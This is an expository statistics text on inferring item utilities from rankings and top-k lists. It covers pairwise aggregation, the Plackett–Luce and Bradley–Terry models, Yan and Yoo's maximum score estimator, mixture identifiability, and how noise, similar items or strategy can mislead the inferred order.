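A does better than B in each of the first two rows but worse in the last. Most rankings start with A and then B, so when we see the second and third positions, B has often beaten a light item. These easy wins make up 83 percent of B's comparisons with light items, but only 44 percent of A's. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when we combine groups of different sizes.

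A beats B in 66 percent of their head-to-head comparisons, but the twenty light items give B the higher total Borda score, 18.7 to A's 17.8. More data would make Borda more certain to rank B above A, which is the wrong order. Copeland ranks them correctly, with 21 wins for A and 20 for B. Both orderings would stay the same if the light items' weights differed slightly from one another.

A variant of the Bradley–Terry likelihood that gives every pair of items the same influence, however often we observe the pair, also fails here. Its fitted weights must then match each item's total share of wins, so it always gives the same order as Borda. Borda orders the items correctly when we see only the first two positions, because the shares of wins within each pair then follow a Bradley–Terry formula whose weights rise with utility.

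#### The simulations

The simulations used three, four, five or seven items and measured how many pairs each method put in the wrong order, averaged over 500 runs. The failure above comes from mixing two pairs of positions, so it could not occur here because each setting used one fixed pair.

All the methods did fairly well. The Bradley–Terry likelihood was slightly better than the rest. Feedback arc set was visibly worse, even though it is one of the methods with a proven guarantee in the large-sample limit, so such a guarantee is little help in choosing the best method for a small sample.

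The task was hardest when the two items held neighbouring positions, which the swap ratio explains. In the running example, A is ahead 60 percent of the time when A and B hold the first two positions, and 83 percent when they hold the first and last.

When the rankings came from a Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability falls with its distance from a central ranking, Copeland was much better than all the other methods and the Bradley–Terry likelihood became worse. A Mallows model has no weights to estimate, so it is better suited to methods that use only which item in each pair the majority ranked higher.

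The paper also used 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Because the true order is unknown, it compared each method's estimate from one pair per person with the same method's estimate from the complete rankings. The methods performed about equally, and all did better when the pair of positions was random than when it was fixed.

### Utilities that depend on attributes

So far, each item has had one fixed utility. In many studies, an item's attributes differ between people. A hotel room may cost one person €60 and another €70, for example. Economists then usually write the utility of item $j$ for person $n$ as

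$$v_{nj} = b_1 x_{nj1} + b_2 x_{nj2} + \cdots,$$

where the $x$'s are observed attributes and the $b$'s are coefficients that everyone shares. The task is to find the coefficients, which then give the order of the utilities for any set of attributes. With Gumbel noise, this is the rank-ordered logit, and we can estimate it by maximum likelihood.

Yan and Yoo instead propose the *generalized maximum score* estimator, which doesn't specify the noise distribution. It assumes only that, for given attributes, one item has a higher utility than another exactly when people rank it above the other more often than below. If that is true, the correct coefficients should agree with more of the observed comparisons than any others do, at least in a large sample. The estimator therefore chooses the coefficients $b$ that maximise

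$$Q(b) = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{j<k} \Big[ 1(j \text{ above } k)\,1(v_{nj} \ge v_{nk}) + 1(k \text{ above } j)\,1(v_{nk} > v_{nj}) \Big],$$

where $1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For each person, the inner sum counts the pairs that the coefficients put in the same order as the person did. In top-k lists, a listed item counts as above an unlisted one, and pairs of unlisted items add nothing.

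#### A worked score

Suppose three people each rank three hotel rooms. Room P has two stars, Q has three and R has four, but the prices differ between people.

| Person | Price of P | Price of Q | Price of R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €60 | €80 | €130 | Q, P, R |
| 2 | €70 | €100 | €120 | R, Q, P |
| 3 | €50 | €90 | €100 | P, R, Q |

Rankings don't determine the scale of utility, so we can fix the coefficient of price at −1. The utility of a room is then $b \times \text{stars} - \text{price}$, where $b$ is the value of one star in euros. If a star is worth €32, the utilities for person 3 are 14 for P, 6 for Q and 28 for R. This gives the order R, P, Q, which agrees with person 3's ranking on two of the three pairs.

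| Value of a star | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| €22 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| €32 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| €45 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| €60 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

No value agrees with all nine pairs. The highest possible score is 8, and every value between €30 and €35 achieves it.

With complete rankings, maximising the score is the same as maximising the average of *Kendall's rank correlation* within each person. If the coefficients agree with a person on $m$ of the $J(J-1)/2$ pairs among $J$ items, that person's correlation is

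$$\tau = \frac{2m}{J(J-1)/2} - 1,$$

which is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. At €32, the three correlations are 1, 1 and 1/3.

### What the noise must satisfy

The estimator's assumption holds for complete rankings if every noise difference has a median of zero and a strictly increasing distribution function. Item $j$ ranks above item $k$ when $\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_j < v_j - v_k$, and under these conditions the probability of this is above one half exactly when $v_j > v_k$. If the distribution function is strictly increasing, the zero median is also necessary, because without it two items with equal utilities would not each be ahead half the time.

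This condition is much weaker than the assumptions of the rank-ordered logit. Normal noise satisfies it, and so do nested logit models, in which similar items have correlated noise. Different people can follow different models, as long as each satisfies the condition.

An estimator that uses only the order of items allows the amount of noise in choices to differ between people. If one person's noise is five times as large as another's, that person's rankings agree less often with the order of the utilities, but a majority still place the higher-utility item above the other. A logit model that ignores these differences can give the wrong coefficients.

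Coefficients can also differ between people, but Yan and Yoo's argument then needs a stronger assumption than they state. They treat the differences in taste as extra noise and require them to have a median of zero. But the sum of two independent quantities that each have a median of zero does not always have a median of zero. If a few people care far more about stars than everyone else does, the sum can have a positive median. The argument works if the taste differences and the noise differences are each symmetric around zero, as in the usual model with normally distributed coefficients.

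Exchangeable noise is a sufficient condition for partial lists, where a zero median isn't enough. Noise terms are *exchangeable* if swapping the noise of any two items never changes the joint probability. The overall amount of noise can still differ between people. The Plackett–Luce model has exchangeable noise, so under that model the estimator works for lists of any length if people consider every item.

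If people overlook items, counting unlisted items as lower than listed ones can make this estimator wrong too. Under the Plackett–Luce model, we could avoid the problem by scoring only the pairs in which a person lists both items, as long as which items a person considers doesn't depend on their taste. But short lists from a large pool would leave very few such pairs.

### Why an attribute must vary continuously

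In the hotel example, we could not tell from the data whether a star is worth €31 or €34. Each pair of rooms shows only whether a star is worth more or less than some threshold. For person 1, Q costs €20 more than P and has one more star, so ranking Q above P suggests that a star is worth more than €20. To find the exact value, we need pairs with thresholds arbitrarily close to it.

Yan and Yoo therefore require at least one attribute, such as price, whose difference between two items can take any value, whatever the other attributes are. If every attribute has only a few fixed levels, a range of coefficients can tie for the highest score even with unlimited data. A logit model doesn't need an attribute whose differences can take any value, because it also uses the size of each majority. In extra simulations with only discrete attributes, Yan and Yoo found that the range was narrow for an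 attribute's coefficient but much wider for the items' fixed utility differences.

Even with continuous prices, any finite sample has only finitely many thresholds. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (Rosen and Ura, 2020) addresses this for choices between two options. Charles Manski had introduced maximum score estimation in 1975 for choices among several options and analysed the two-option case in 1985. Rosen and Ura test each possible set of coefficients separately. If the coefficients are right, people should choose the option with the higher utility at least half the time. The test rejects the coefficients if the data violate this by more than a series of fair coin tosses plausibly would. It is valid for any sample size and doesn't need a continuous attribute.

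### Slow convergence and smoothing

The error of the maximum score estimator shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$, and that of a correct likelihood model in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore requires eight times as many people with the maximum score estimator, compared with four times as many with the likelihood model.

We can see where the cube root comes from by moving a coefficient a small distance $\delta$ from its true value. This changes the predicted order only for pairs with nearly equal utilities, which make up roughly a fraction $\delta$ of all pairs. People are almost evenly split on these pairs, with the majority's lead also of order $\delta$, so the expected score falls by only about $\delta^2$. The random error in the score difference is about $\sqrt{\delta/N}$. We can detect the wrong coefficient only once $\delta^2$ exceeds this error, which happens when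 $\delta$ is about $N^{-1/3}$.

The resulting estimates don't follow a normal distribution, and the standard bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate on resampled data, doesn't give valid confidence intervals. Joel Horowitz dealt with similar problems in the two-option case by smoothing the score, and Yan and Yoo extend this to rankings. They replace the step from 0 to 1 at $v_j = v_k$ with a gradual rise, $K((v_j - v_k)/h)$. The function $K$ can be the normal distribution function, and the width $h$ shrinks as the sample grows.

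A larger $h$ reduces the random error, which is of order $1/\sqrt{Nh}$, but adds a bias of order $h^d$. Here $d$ is a whole number that is larger when the ranking probabilities and the distribution of attributes are smoother. The two errors balance when $h$ is of order $N^{-1/(2d+1)}$, and the total error is then of order

$$N^{-d/(2d+1)}.$$

For $d = 2$ this rate is $N^{-2/5}$, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many people. For $d \ge 2$, the smoothed estimates are approximately normal in large samples, so we can calculate ordinary standard errors. A $d$ above 2 brings the rate closer to $N^{-1/2}$ but requires stronger assumptions and a different $K$.

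### How the score compares with a logit

Yan and Yoo tested the estimators on simulated people who each ranked four items with two attributes. The coefficients on both attributes were 1, or averaged 1 where tastes varied, so the correct ratio between them was 1. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated ratio over 1,000 samples, each with complete rankings from 1,000 people.

| Noise in the simulated rankings | Rank-ordered logit | Maximum score | Smoothed score |
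|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.098 |
| Normal | 0.059 | 0.155 | 0.113 |
| Normal, larger for some people | 0.361 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| Normal, larger for some items | 0.464 | 0.127 | 0.085 |
| Gumbel, with tastes that vary | 0.284 | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Normal, larger for some items, with tastes that vary | 0.547 | 0.158 | 0.111 |

If the Plackett–Luce model is right, using the maximum score estimator instead of the logit nearly triples the error. The logit also does well with normally distributed noise of constant size. In the other four rows, its error is mostly bias, which more data would not remove. When noise differed between people, doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 reduced the logit's error by only 1 percent and the maximum score estimator's error by 20 percent, close to the 21 percent that the cube-root rate predicts.

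A mixed logit, which lets coefficients vary between people, did better than the plain logit in the last four rows, but not in the first two. In the three rows with normal noise that varied in size, its error was 0.15 to 0.17, still larger than the smoothed score's.

The smoothed score's confidence intervals were too narrow. Where the method was consistent, its 95 percent intervals contained the true ratio only 88 to 92 percent of the time.

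In the simulations, when noise was larger for some items, the maximum score estimate was about 22 percent too high if people gave only their first choice and 8 percent too high if they gave top-2 lists. With complete rankings, it had practically no bias.

In the same simulation, the logit's estimate became worse with longer lists. It was 20 percent too low for first choices, 36 percent for top-2 lists and 46 percent for complete rankings. This change came entirely from fitting the wrong model, because the simulated people ranked every item exactly according to their utilities and noise. A change like this therefore doesn't by itself show that people rank their lower choices carelessly, though some researchers take it as a sign that they do.

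### Comparing items or comparing people

Aaron Han's *maximum rank correlation* estimator compares people rather than items. It applies when each person has a single outcome, such as a wage. As Yan and Yoo describe it, the method chooses coefficients so that people with a higher predicted index also tend to have a higher outcome. With 1,000 people, it compares 499,500 pairs of people. If the same people each rank four items, the generalized maximum score estimator compares 6,000 pairs of items, six for each person.

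Han's method requires noise that is independent of the attributes, because it compares outcomes between people. The maximum score estimator makes no such comparison, so the amount of noise can depend on the person and on the attributes.

### Utility order from first choices alone

*Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* examines when one can infer the order of the items' utilities from the share of people who choose each item. Its results concern a single choice, which is a top-k list with $k = 1$.

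The starting point is a result by Manski. If people consider every item and the noise is independent and identically distributed, or just exchangeable, the items' shares of first choices are in the same order as their utilities. The paper shows that this order also holds when people make some kinds of mistake, such as picking their favourite of four items with a fixed probability above 25 percent and otherwise picking one of the other three at random.

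Limited attention is harder to allow for. Suppose there are three items, A, B and C, and let $\gamma_S$ be the probability that a person considers exactly the set $S$, regardless of their tastes. If all the utilities were equal, item $i$'s share of choices would be

$$\pi_i = \sum_{S \text{ containing } i} \frac{\gamma_S}{|S|},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of items in $S$. The paper proves that we can compare A and B without knowing the noise distribution if C is neutral between them. When people sometimes consider all three items, this means that they consider "A and C only" as often as "B and C only". A then has the higher utility exactly when its actual share $P_A$ exceeds $\pi_A$ by more than $P_B$ exceeds $\pi_B$.

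For example, suppose 50 percent of people consider all three items, 10 percent consider only A and C, 10 percent consider only B and C, and 30 percent consider only B. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the shares are as follows.

| Item | Share if utilities were equal | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.217 | 0.366 | +0.149 |
| B | 0.517 | 0.510 | −0.007 |
| C | 0.267 | 0.125 | −0.142 |

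More people choose B than A, but only because many people consider no item except B. A's share is higher than it would be if the utilities were equal, so we correctly infer that A has the higher utility.

If C is not neutral, the same choice shares can come from opposite orders of the utilities. In one of the paper's examples, 80 percent of people consider all three items, 18 percent consider only the first and third, 1.5 percent only the second and third, and 0.5 percent only the first and second. One exchangeable noise distribution gives choice shares of 16, 12.8 and 71.2 percent with the first item's utility above the second's, and another gives the same shares with it below, so no rule based on these shares could be right in both cases.

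Neutrality is a strict condition. If people consider each item independently, as in Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues' model, C is neutral between A and B only when people consider A and B equally often.

If we know the attention probabilities and the shape of the noise distribution, we don't need neutrality. The paper proves that different sets of utility differences, measured relative to the amount of noise, then produce different choice shares, as long as the consideration sets link all the items together. The proof covers exchangeable noise, including the Gumbel noise of the Plackett–Luce model, and the amount of noise may depend on the attributes. If people consider every item, a similar result holds for some noise distributions that are not exchangeable. But if we don't know the noise distribution and it need not be exchangeable, no single rule recovers the order from the shares.

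## When pairwise order misleads

A pairwise majority can favor the wrong item even when the sample is large and nobody overlooks an item. The Plackett–Luce model also assumes that everyone shares one set of utilities, that every item has the same kind of independent noise, and that people make every pick in the same way and report it honestly. If one of these assumptions fails, collecting complete rankings can solve the problem or make it worse.

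### Groups with different utilities

Suppose everyone makes a top-2 list. For 70 percent of people, A has a weight of 4 and B has a weight of 2, and their pool also contains ninety-four other items, each with weight 1. For the other 30 percent, A has a weight of 2 and B has a weight of 4, and the only other items in their pool are C and D, each with weight 1.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
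|---|---|---|---|
| Lists naming both A and B | 0.16% | 41.7% | 12.6% |
| A's share, both-listed | 0.505 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| A's share, either-listed | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.407 |
| A's share, complete rankings | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.567 |

B leads A by about 60 to 40 among lists that include both, although most people value A more. The minority makes up less than a third of the population but writes 99 percent of these lists, because A and B have few competitors in the minority's small pool. The either-listed comparison fails for the same reason. The minority's lists would hardly change if it could choose from all ninety-six items but gave ninety-two of them almost no weight, so the problem can arise even when both groups have the same pool.

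Complete rankings help here because each person then contributes exactly one comparison of A and B. But the item ahead in most complete rankings isn't always the one the larger group prefers, because a minority's strong preference can outweigh a majority's weak one. If 70 percent of people give A and B weights of 1.2 and 1, and the other 30 percent give them weights of 1 and 9, B is ahead in 59 percent of complete rankings.

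As we saw earlier, combining groups is safe if they agree on which of the two items has the higher utility.

### Fitting a mixture

The usual remedy is a *mixture* of Plackett–Luce models, which gives each group its own weights. If group $g$ makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of the population and has weights $w^{(g)}$, the probability of a list is

$$P(\text{list}) = \sum_g \alpha_g \, P(\text{list} \mid w^{(g)}).$$

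We don't know who belongs to which group, so most algorithms alternate between two steps. First, they use the current estimates to calculate the probability that each list came from each group. In the example, the list "B, A" comes from the minority with probability 0.99. Then the algorithms re-estimate each group's weights, counting each list in proportion to its probability of coming from that group.

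The log-likelihood of a mixture of Plackett–Luce models can have several peaks, unlike that of a single model, so the result depends on the starting point. Many researchers run the fit several times from random starting points. Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, instead describe each complete ranking by its pairwise results, cluster similar rankings, and estimate starting utilities from each cluster. They prove an upper bound on the error of these estimates under certain conditions.

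No algorithm can tell two mixtures apart if they produce exactly the same lists. Suppose there are four items, and the three other than A have equal weights within each group. The table describes two populations.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First population | 50% of people, who pick A first with probability 0.10 | 50% of people, who pick A first with probability 0.70 |
| Second population | 72% of people, who pick A first with probability 0.20 | 28% of people, who pick A first with probability 0.91 |

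In both populations, A comes first in 40 percent of top-2 lists and second in 18 percent. Since the other three items are interchangeable, each top-2 list is equally likely in the two populations. But half of the first population values A above B, compared with 28 percent of the second. We therefore couldn't determine which population we were sampling from top-2 lists, however many we collected. We could with complete rankings, because A comes last in 29 percent of them in the first population and 24 percent in the second.

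The lists cannot determine the mixture because they provide only two independent numbers, A's shares of first and second places, while the mixture has three unknowns: A's weight in each group and the size of one group. In general, $G$ groups of this kind have $2G - 1$ unknowns and top-$k$ lists provide $k$ numbers, so the lists must name at least $2G - 1$ items. Zhao and Xia prove this requirement using the same kind of population. They also prove that, for two groups and at least four items, either top-3 lists or top-2 lists combined with separate comparisons of every pair are always enough.

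Three groups need at least top-5 lists. As of 2019, it was still an open question whether a given length is always enough for three or more groups (Zhao and Xia, 2019). In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) give a weaker guarantee that covers up to 24 groups for complete rankings of ten items, except for a negligible set of weights. They warn researchers to be very careful when interpreting a mixture's fitted weights.

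Rankings of small assigned sets have similar limits. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of the people always rank A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. If each person ranks at most three of the items, the data look the same as data from a population split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In a simulation with three or four groups, pairwise comparisons assigned rankings to groups no better than guessing, while longer rankings recovered the groups.

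*MoPLEx* uses rankings of answers written by language models, so it lengthens short rankings by generating extra answers and placing them, unordered, at the bottom. In a check with a separately trained scoring model, over 81 percent of the extra answers scored below the originals. The paper also proves that lists with enough extra items can identify the groups, but the proof assumes that any answer could appear on the list. In the lengthened data, the original answers always fill the list, so the proof doesn't show that adding answers this way supplies the missing information.

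### Items with unequal noise

Now suppose everyone has the same utilities but some items have noisier scores than others. A's score is always 0.1 and C's is always 1, while B's is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. B's utility is its average score, 0, so A's is higher.

| B's score | Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | C, A, B | 0.525 |
| Between 0.1 and 1 | C, B, A | 0.225 |
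| Above 1 | B, C, A | 0.250 |

A beats B 52.5 percent of the time, yet B comes first in a quarter of the rankings and A never does. This is because A is reliable but mediocre and can't beat C, while B is erratic and sometimes can. If people name only their first choice, the either-listed comparison gives B every win.

The both-listed comparison can't correct this, because no top-2 list names both A and B. It can also be wrong when such lists exist. Let C's score be 3 half the time and −1 otherwise, so its utility is still 1. A and B then share a top-2 list only when C scores −1 and B scores above −1. B is ahead in 63 percent of these lists, because they leave out the cases where B scores below −1.

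*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a similar example with normal noise. Three options have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, with noise variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. People almost never choose the middle option, because the best one nearly always scores higher. They choose the worst option much more often, because its score varies so much. The paper puts the worst option's share at about one half, but that is the limit as its variance grows, and at a variance of 10 the share is 26 percent.

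Goeree and colleagues add that unequal noise can reverse the whole order. If the noise has standard deviations of 40, 20 and 0.1 for the worst, middle and best options, people choose them about 41, 32 and 27 percent of the time. Exchangeable noise rules this out. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people's choices reverse in this way, so the examples show that reversals are possible, not how often they occur.

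Complete rankings solve the problem in these examples because the noise difference between any two items has a median of zero. They don't help if the noise is lopsided. In another of Goeree and colleagues' constructions, an item with utility 2 has no noise, and an item with utility 1 usually gets a bonus of 2 but occasionally a large penalty. If the bonus comes 90 percent of the time and the penalty is 18, the noise averages zero, but the lower-utility item still ranks first 90 percent of the time. Whether this is misleading depends on if we care about an item's average score or its typical one.

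### Similar items

Noise can also be correlated across items. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions the red bus–blue bus problem as a standard objection to Luce's choice axiom. A commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, so it predicts that the commuter takes each vehicle a third of the time. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and splits the other half between the buses.

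Suppose the buses have a slightly higher utility than the car and each ranks above it 60 percent of the time. Both buses are attractive on the same days, so they always rank next to each other, in random order.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Red bus, blue bus, car | 0.30 |
| Blue bus, red bus, car | 0.30 |
| Car, red bus, blue bus | 0.20 |
| Car, blue bus, red bus | 0.20 |

The car gets 40 percent of first choices and each bus gets only 30 percent, because the buses split their support. Comparing the car with the red bus using only the top-2 lists that include both is even more misleading. The only such list is "Car, red bus", so the car always ranks higher, because when the buses beat the car, they fill both places and the car is not listed.

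With complete rankings, the red bus is ahead of the car 60 percent of the time, as it should be. How the buses relate to each other doesn't affect a comparison between just one of them and the car.

A fitted Plackett–Luce model still gets the size of the gap wrong. When we fit it to the complete rankings, it gives each bus twice the car's weight and predicts that a bus beats the car 67 percent of the time. When we fit it to first choices, it gives the car a third more weight than a bus, so it gets the order wrong too.

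### Less care at lower ranks

People may know which item they like best but put little thought into their fourth or fifth choice. Economists have suspected this since the 1980s, because rank-ordered logit estimates often shrink towards zero as they add lower ranks to the data. In *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, Yan and Yoo (2014) credit Chapman and Staelin (1982) with the observation that estimates change with ranking depth. They credit Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, with the observation that the estimates often shrink steadily.

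Hausman and Ruud's model multiplies all utilities by a factor $\sigma_s$ at the $s$-th pick, which is the same as raising the weights to that power:

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_k) = \prod_{s=1}^{k} \frac{w_{r_s}^{\sigma_s}}{\sum_{j \text{ available}} w_j^{\sigma_s}}.$$

The factor is 1 at the first pick, and a factor of 0 means the person picks at random. The estimated factor often falls from one pick to the next, which researchers have interpreted as growing uncertainty. This interpretation requires people to form new impressions at each pick since, as Yan and Yoo point out, no distribution of noise drawn only once per item can produce the model.

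The either-listed and both-listed comparisons still identify the higher-utility item when people take less care over later picks. The either-listed comparison is right because people still favour that item at every pick where both are available. For the both-listed comparison, consider a list with the higher-utility item $i$ in position $a$ and $j$ in a later position $b$. The ratio of this list's probability to that of the list with $i$ and $j$ swapped now has an extra factor, $(w_i/w_j)^{\sigma_a - \sigma_b}$, which is at least 1 if care never increases. In the running example, A's both-listed share in top-2 lists rises from 0.600 to 0.667 if people make the second pick at random.

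Rising care is more dangerous because it can reverse the order in which two items usually appear. Take the pool of ninety-six items, with A at weight 4, B at 2 and the rest at 1, and let $\sigma_2 = 2$. A is then so strong at the second pick that it comes ahead of B in only 36 percent of the lists naming both. Evidence from surveys suggests that care falls, but it would rise if people hurried their first answer and considered the next more carefully.

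Complete rankings make the problem worse when people stop ranking carefully. If everyone in the ninety-six-item pool picks at random after their first choice, A is ahead of B in only 51 percent of complete rankings, whereas A receives 67 percent of the first choices that go to either item, so it is better to discard the careless picks. People also differ in how far down they can rank, and Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012) warn in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities* that using everyone's complete ranking can then cause substantial bias. They estimate this ability along with the preferences. In van Dijk, Fok and Paap's 2007 version, people belong to hidden groups with different ranking abilities, so the model can use lower ranks from those able to provide them.

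#### Yan and Yoo's reply

We saw a logit estimate shrink with longer lists even though the simulated people made no careless picks. Yan and Yoo calculate what happens when everyone ranks three items exactly by their scores but the noise isn't Gumbel. The noise has the same variance as the standard Gumbel distribution. The table shows the logit estimates that unlimited data would give.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
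|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 2.221 | 1.111 | 0 |
| Uniform noise, first choices | 2.213 | 1.273 | 0 |
| Uniform noise, complete rankings | 1.845 | 0.882 | 0 |
| Normal noise, first choices | 2.326 | 1.304 | 0 |
| Normal noise, complete rankings | 1.974 | 0.952 | 0 |

The probabilities for uniform noise show why the estimates shrink. Of the first choices that go to item 2 or item 3, item 2 gets 25 of every 32, or 78 percent. Under the choice axiom, it should get the same share of second choices when item 1 comes first. It actually gets 69 percent, so the second choice looks more random even though people make it just as carefully. The share is lower because uniform noise has a maximum, so item 3 can seldom score high enough to come first but has a better chance of coming second.

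In Yan and Yoo's simulations with 500 people and uniform noise, the standard test for consistent ranking rejected consistency in 79 percent of samples instead of the intended 5 percent. Hausman and Ruud's model gave a second-pick factor of about 0.65. With five items and normal noise, the factors for the second, third and fourth picks were 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63, a decline that fatigue would also produce.

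The reply does not establish how much of the shrinkage in real surveys comes from carelessness. The maximum score estimator could help separate the two explanations, since its estimates should stay stable across ranks if people are consistent and the noise is exchangeable. Nair, Bhat and colleagues also dispute that shrinking estimates show that rankings are unreliable. They propose a model with normal noise instead, which would be right only if the noise is normal.

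### Picking the worst item first

Some people make a ranking by repeatedly eliminating the item they like least. If they eliminate items with probability proportional to $1/w$, the choice axiom applies to choosing the worst remaining item instead of the best. As we saw earlier, this changes the probabilities of whole rankings but not the probabilities for the order of any pair.

When people pick the best item first, C and D have no effect on the odds of A against B for first place. They do affect those odds when people pick the worst item first, because an item must then survive every elimination to come first, and A's advantage over B counts each time. In that case, C and D have no effect on the odds of A against B for last place.

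| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place, picking the best first | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| First place, picking the worst first | 0.573 | 0.256 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Last place, picking the best first | 0.043 | 0.155 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| Last place, picking the worst first | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.364 | 0.364 |

The elimination model also has the swap property, so the order of any two items remains correct, but the estimated ratio of their weights can be very wrong. If people rank from the bottom up and we fit the usual model to their top-ranked items, we estimate that A has 6.7 times the weight of C, when the true ratio is 4. Comparing the items in pairs from complete rankings gives the correct ratio, but the usual model's full likelihood would still be based on the wrong sequence of picks.

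A researcher can introduce the same error by coding the ranks backwards in software. Stata's manual warns that reversing the ranking in a rank-ordered logit doesn't simply flip the signs of the estimates.

### Lists shaped by strategy

Students consider their admission chances when they list the schools they will apply to. Suppose a student can apply to two of three schools. Relative to getting in nowhere, the student values X at 10, Y at 7 and Z at 5, and the chances of admission are 5, 40 and 90 percent. The less preferred school matters only if the other one rejects the student, so the expected values are as follows.

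| Applications | Expected value |
|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.40 × 7 = 3.16 |
| X and Z | 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.90 × 5 = 4.78 |
| Y and Z | 0.40 × 7 + 0.60 × 0.90 × 5 = 5.50 |

The best plan leaves out X, the student's favourite school. The either-listed comparison would then rank Z above X, although the student values X twice as much. Students with the same values but better chances of admission would apply to X, so the lists partly reflect those chances.

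Comparing only schools that a student applied to, or got into, doesn't remove the problem. *Prestige in Numbers* (Echenique and Olabisi, 2025) describes two engineering schools that mainly attract students who want a technical career. Most students overall think the first is better, but the technical students tend to choose the second when both admit them. Few other students ever face that choice, so the comparison favors the second school.

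Echenique and Olabisi rank schools using applicants' test scores instead of comparing each student's schools directly. In their model, students with higher scores apply to more selective schools, so the scores of a school's applicants indicate its position. They apply this to more than 490,000 people who took the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools, and their ranking has a correlation of 0.72 with a leading published one. The method assumes that the most prestigious schools are also the most selective, and it estimates a shared ranking instead of individual students' utilities.

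A complete ranking of all the schools would help if students had no reason to hide their preferences, for example in a survey that admissions offices never see, but not if the ranking affected admission. If schools favour applicants who rank them first, the student above has a reason to put Z first, and even the order of the listed schools no longer reflects utility.
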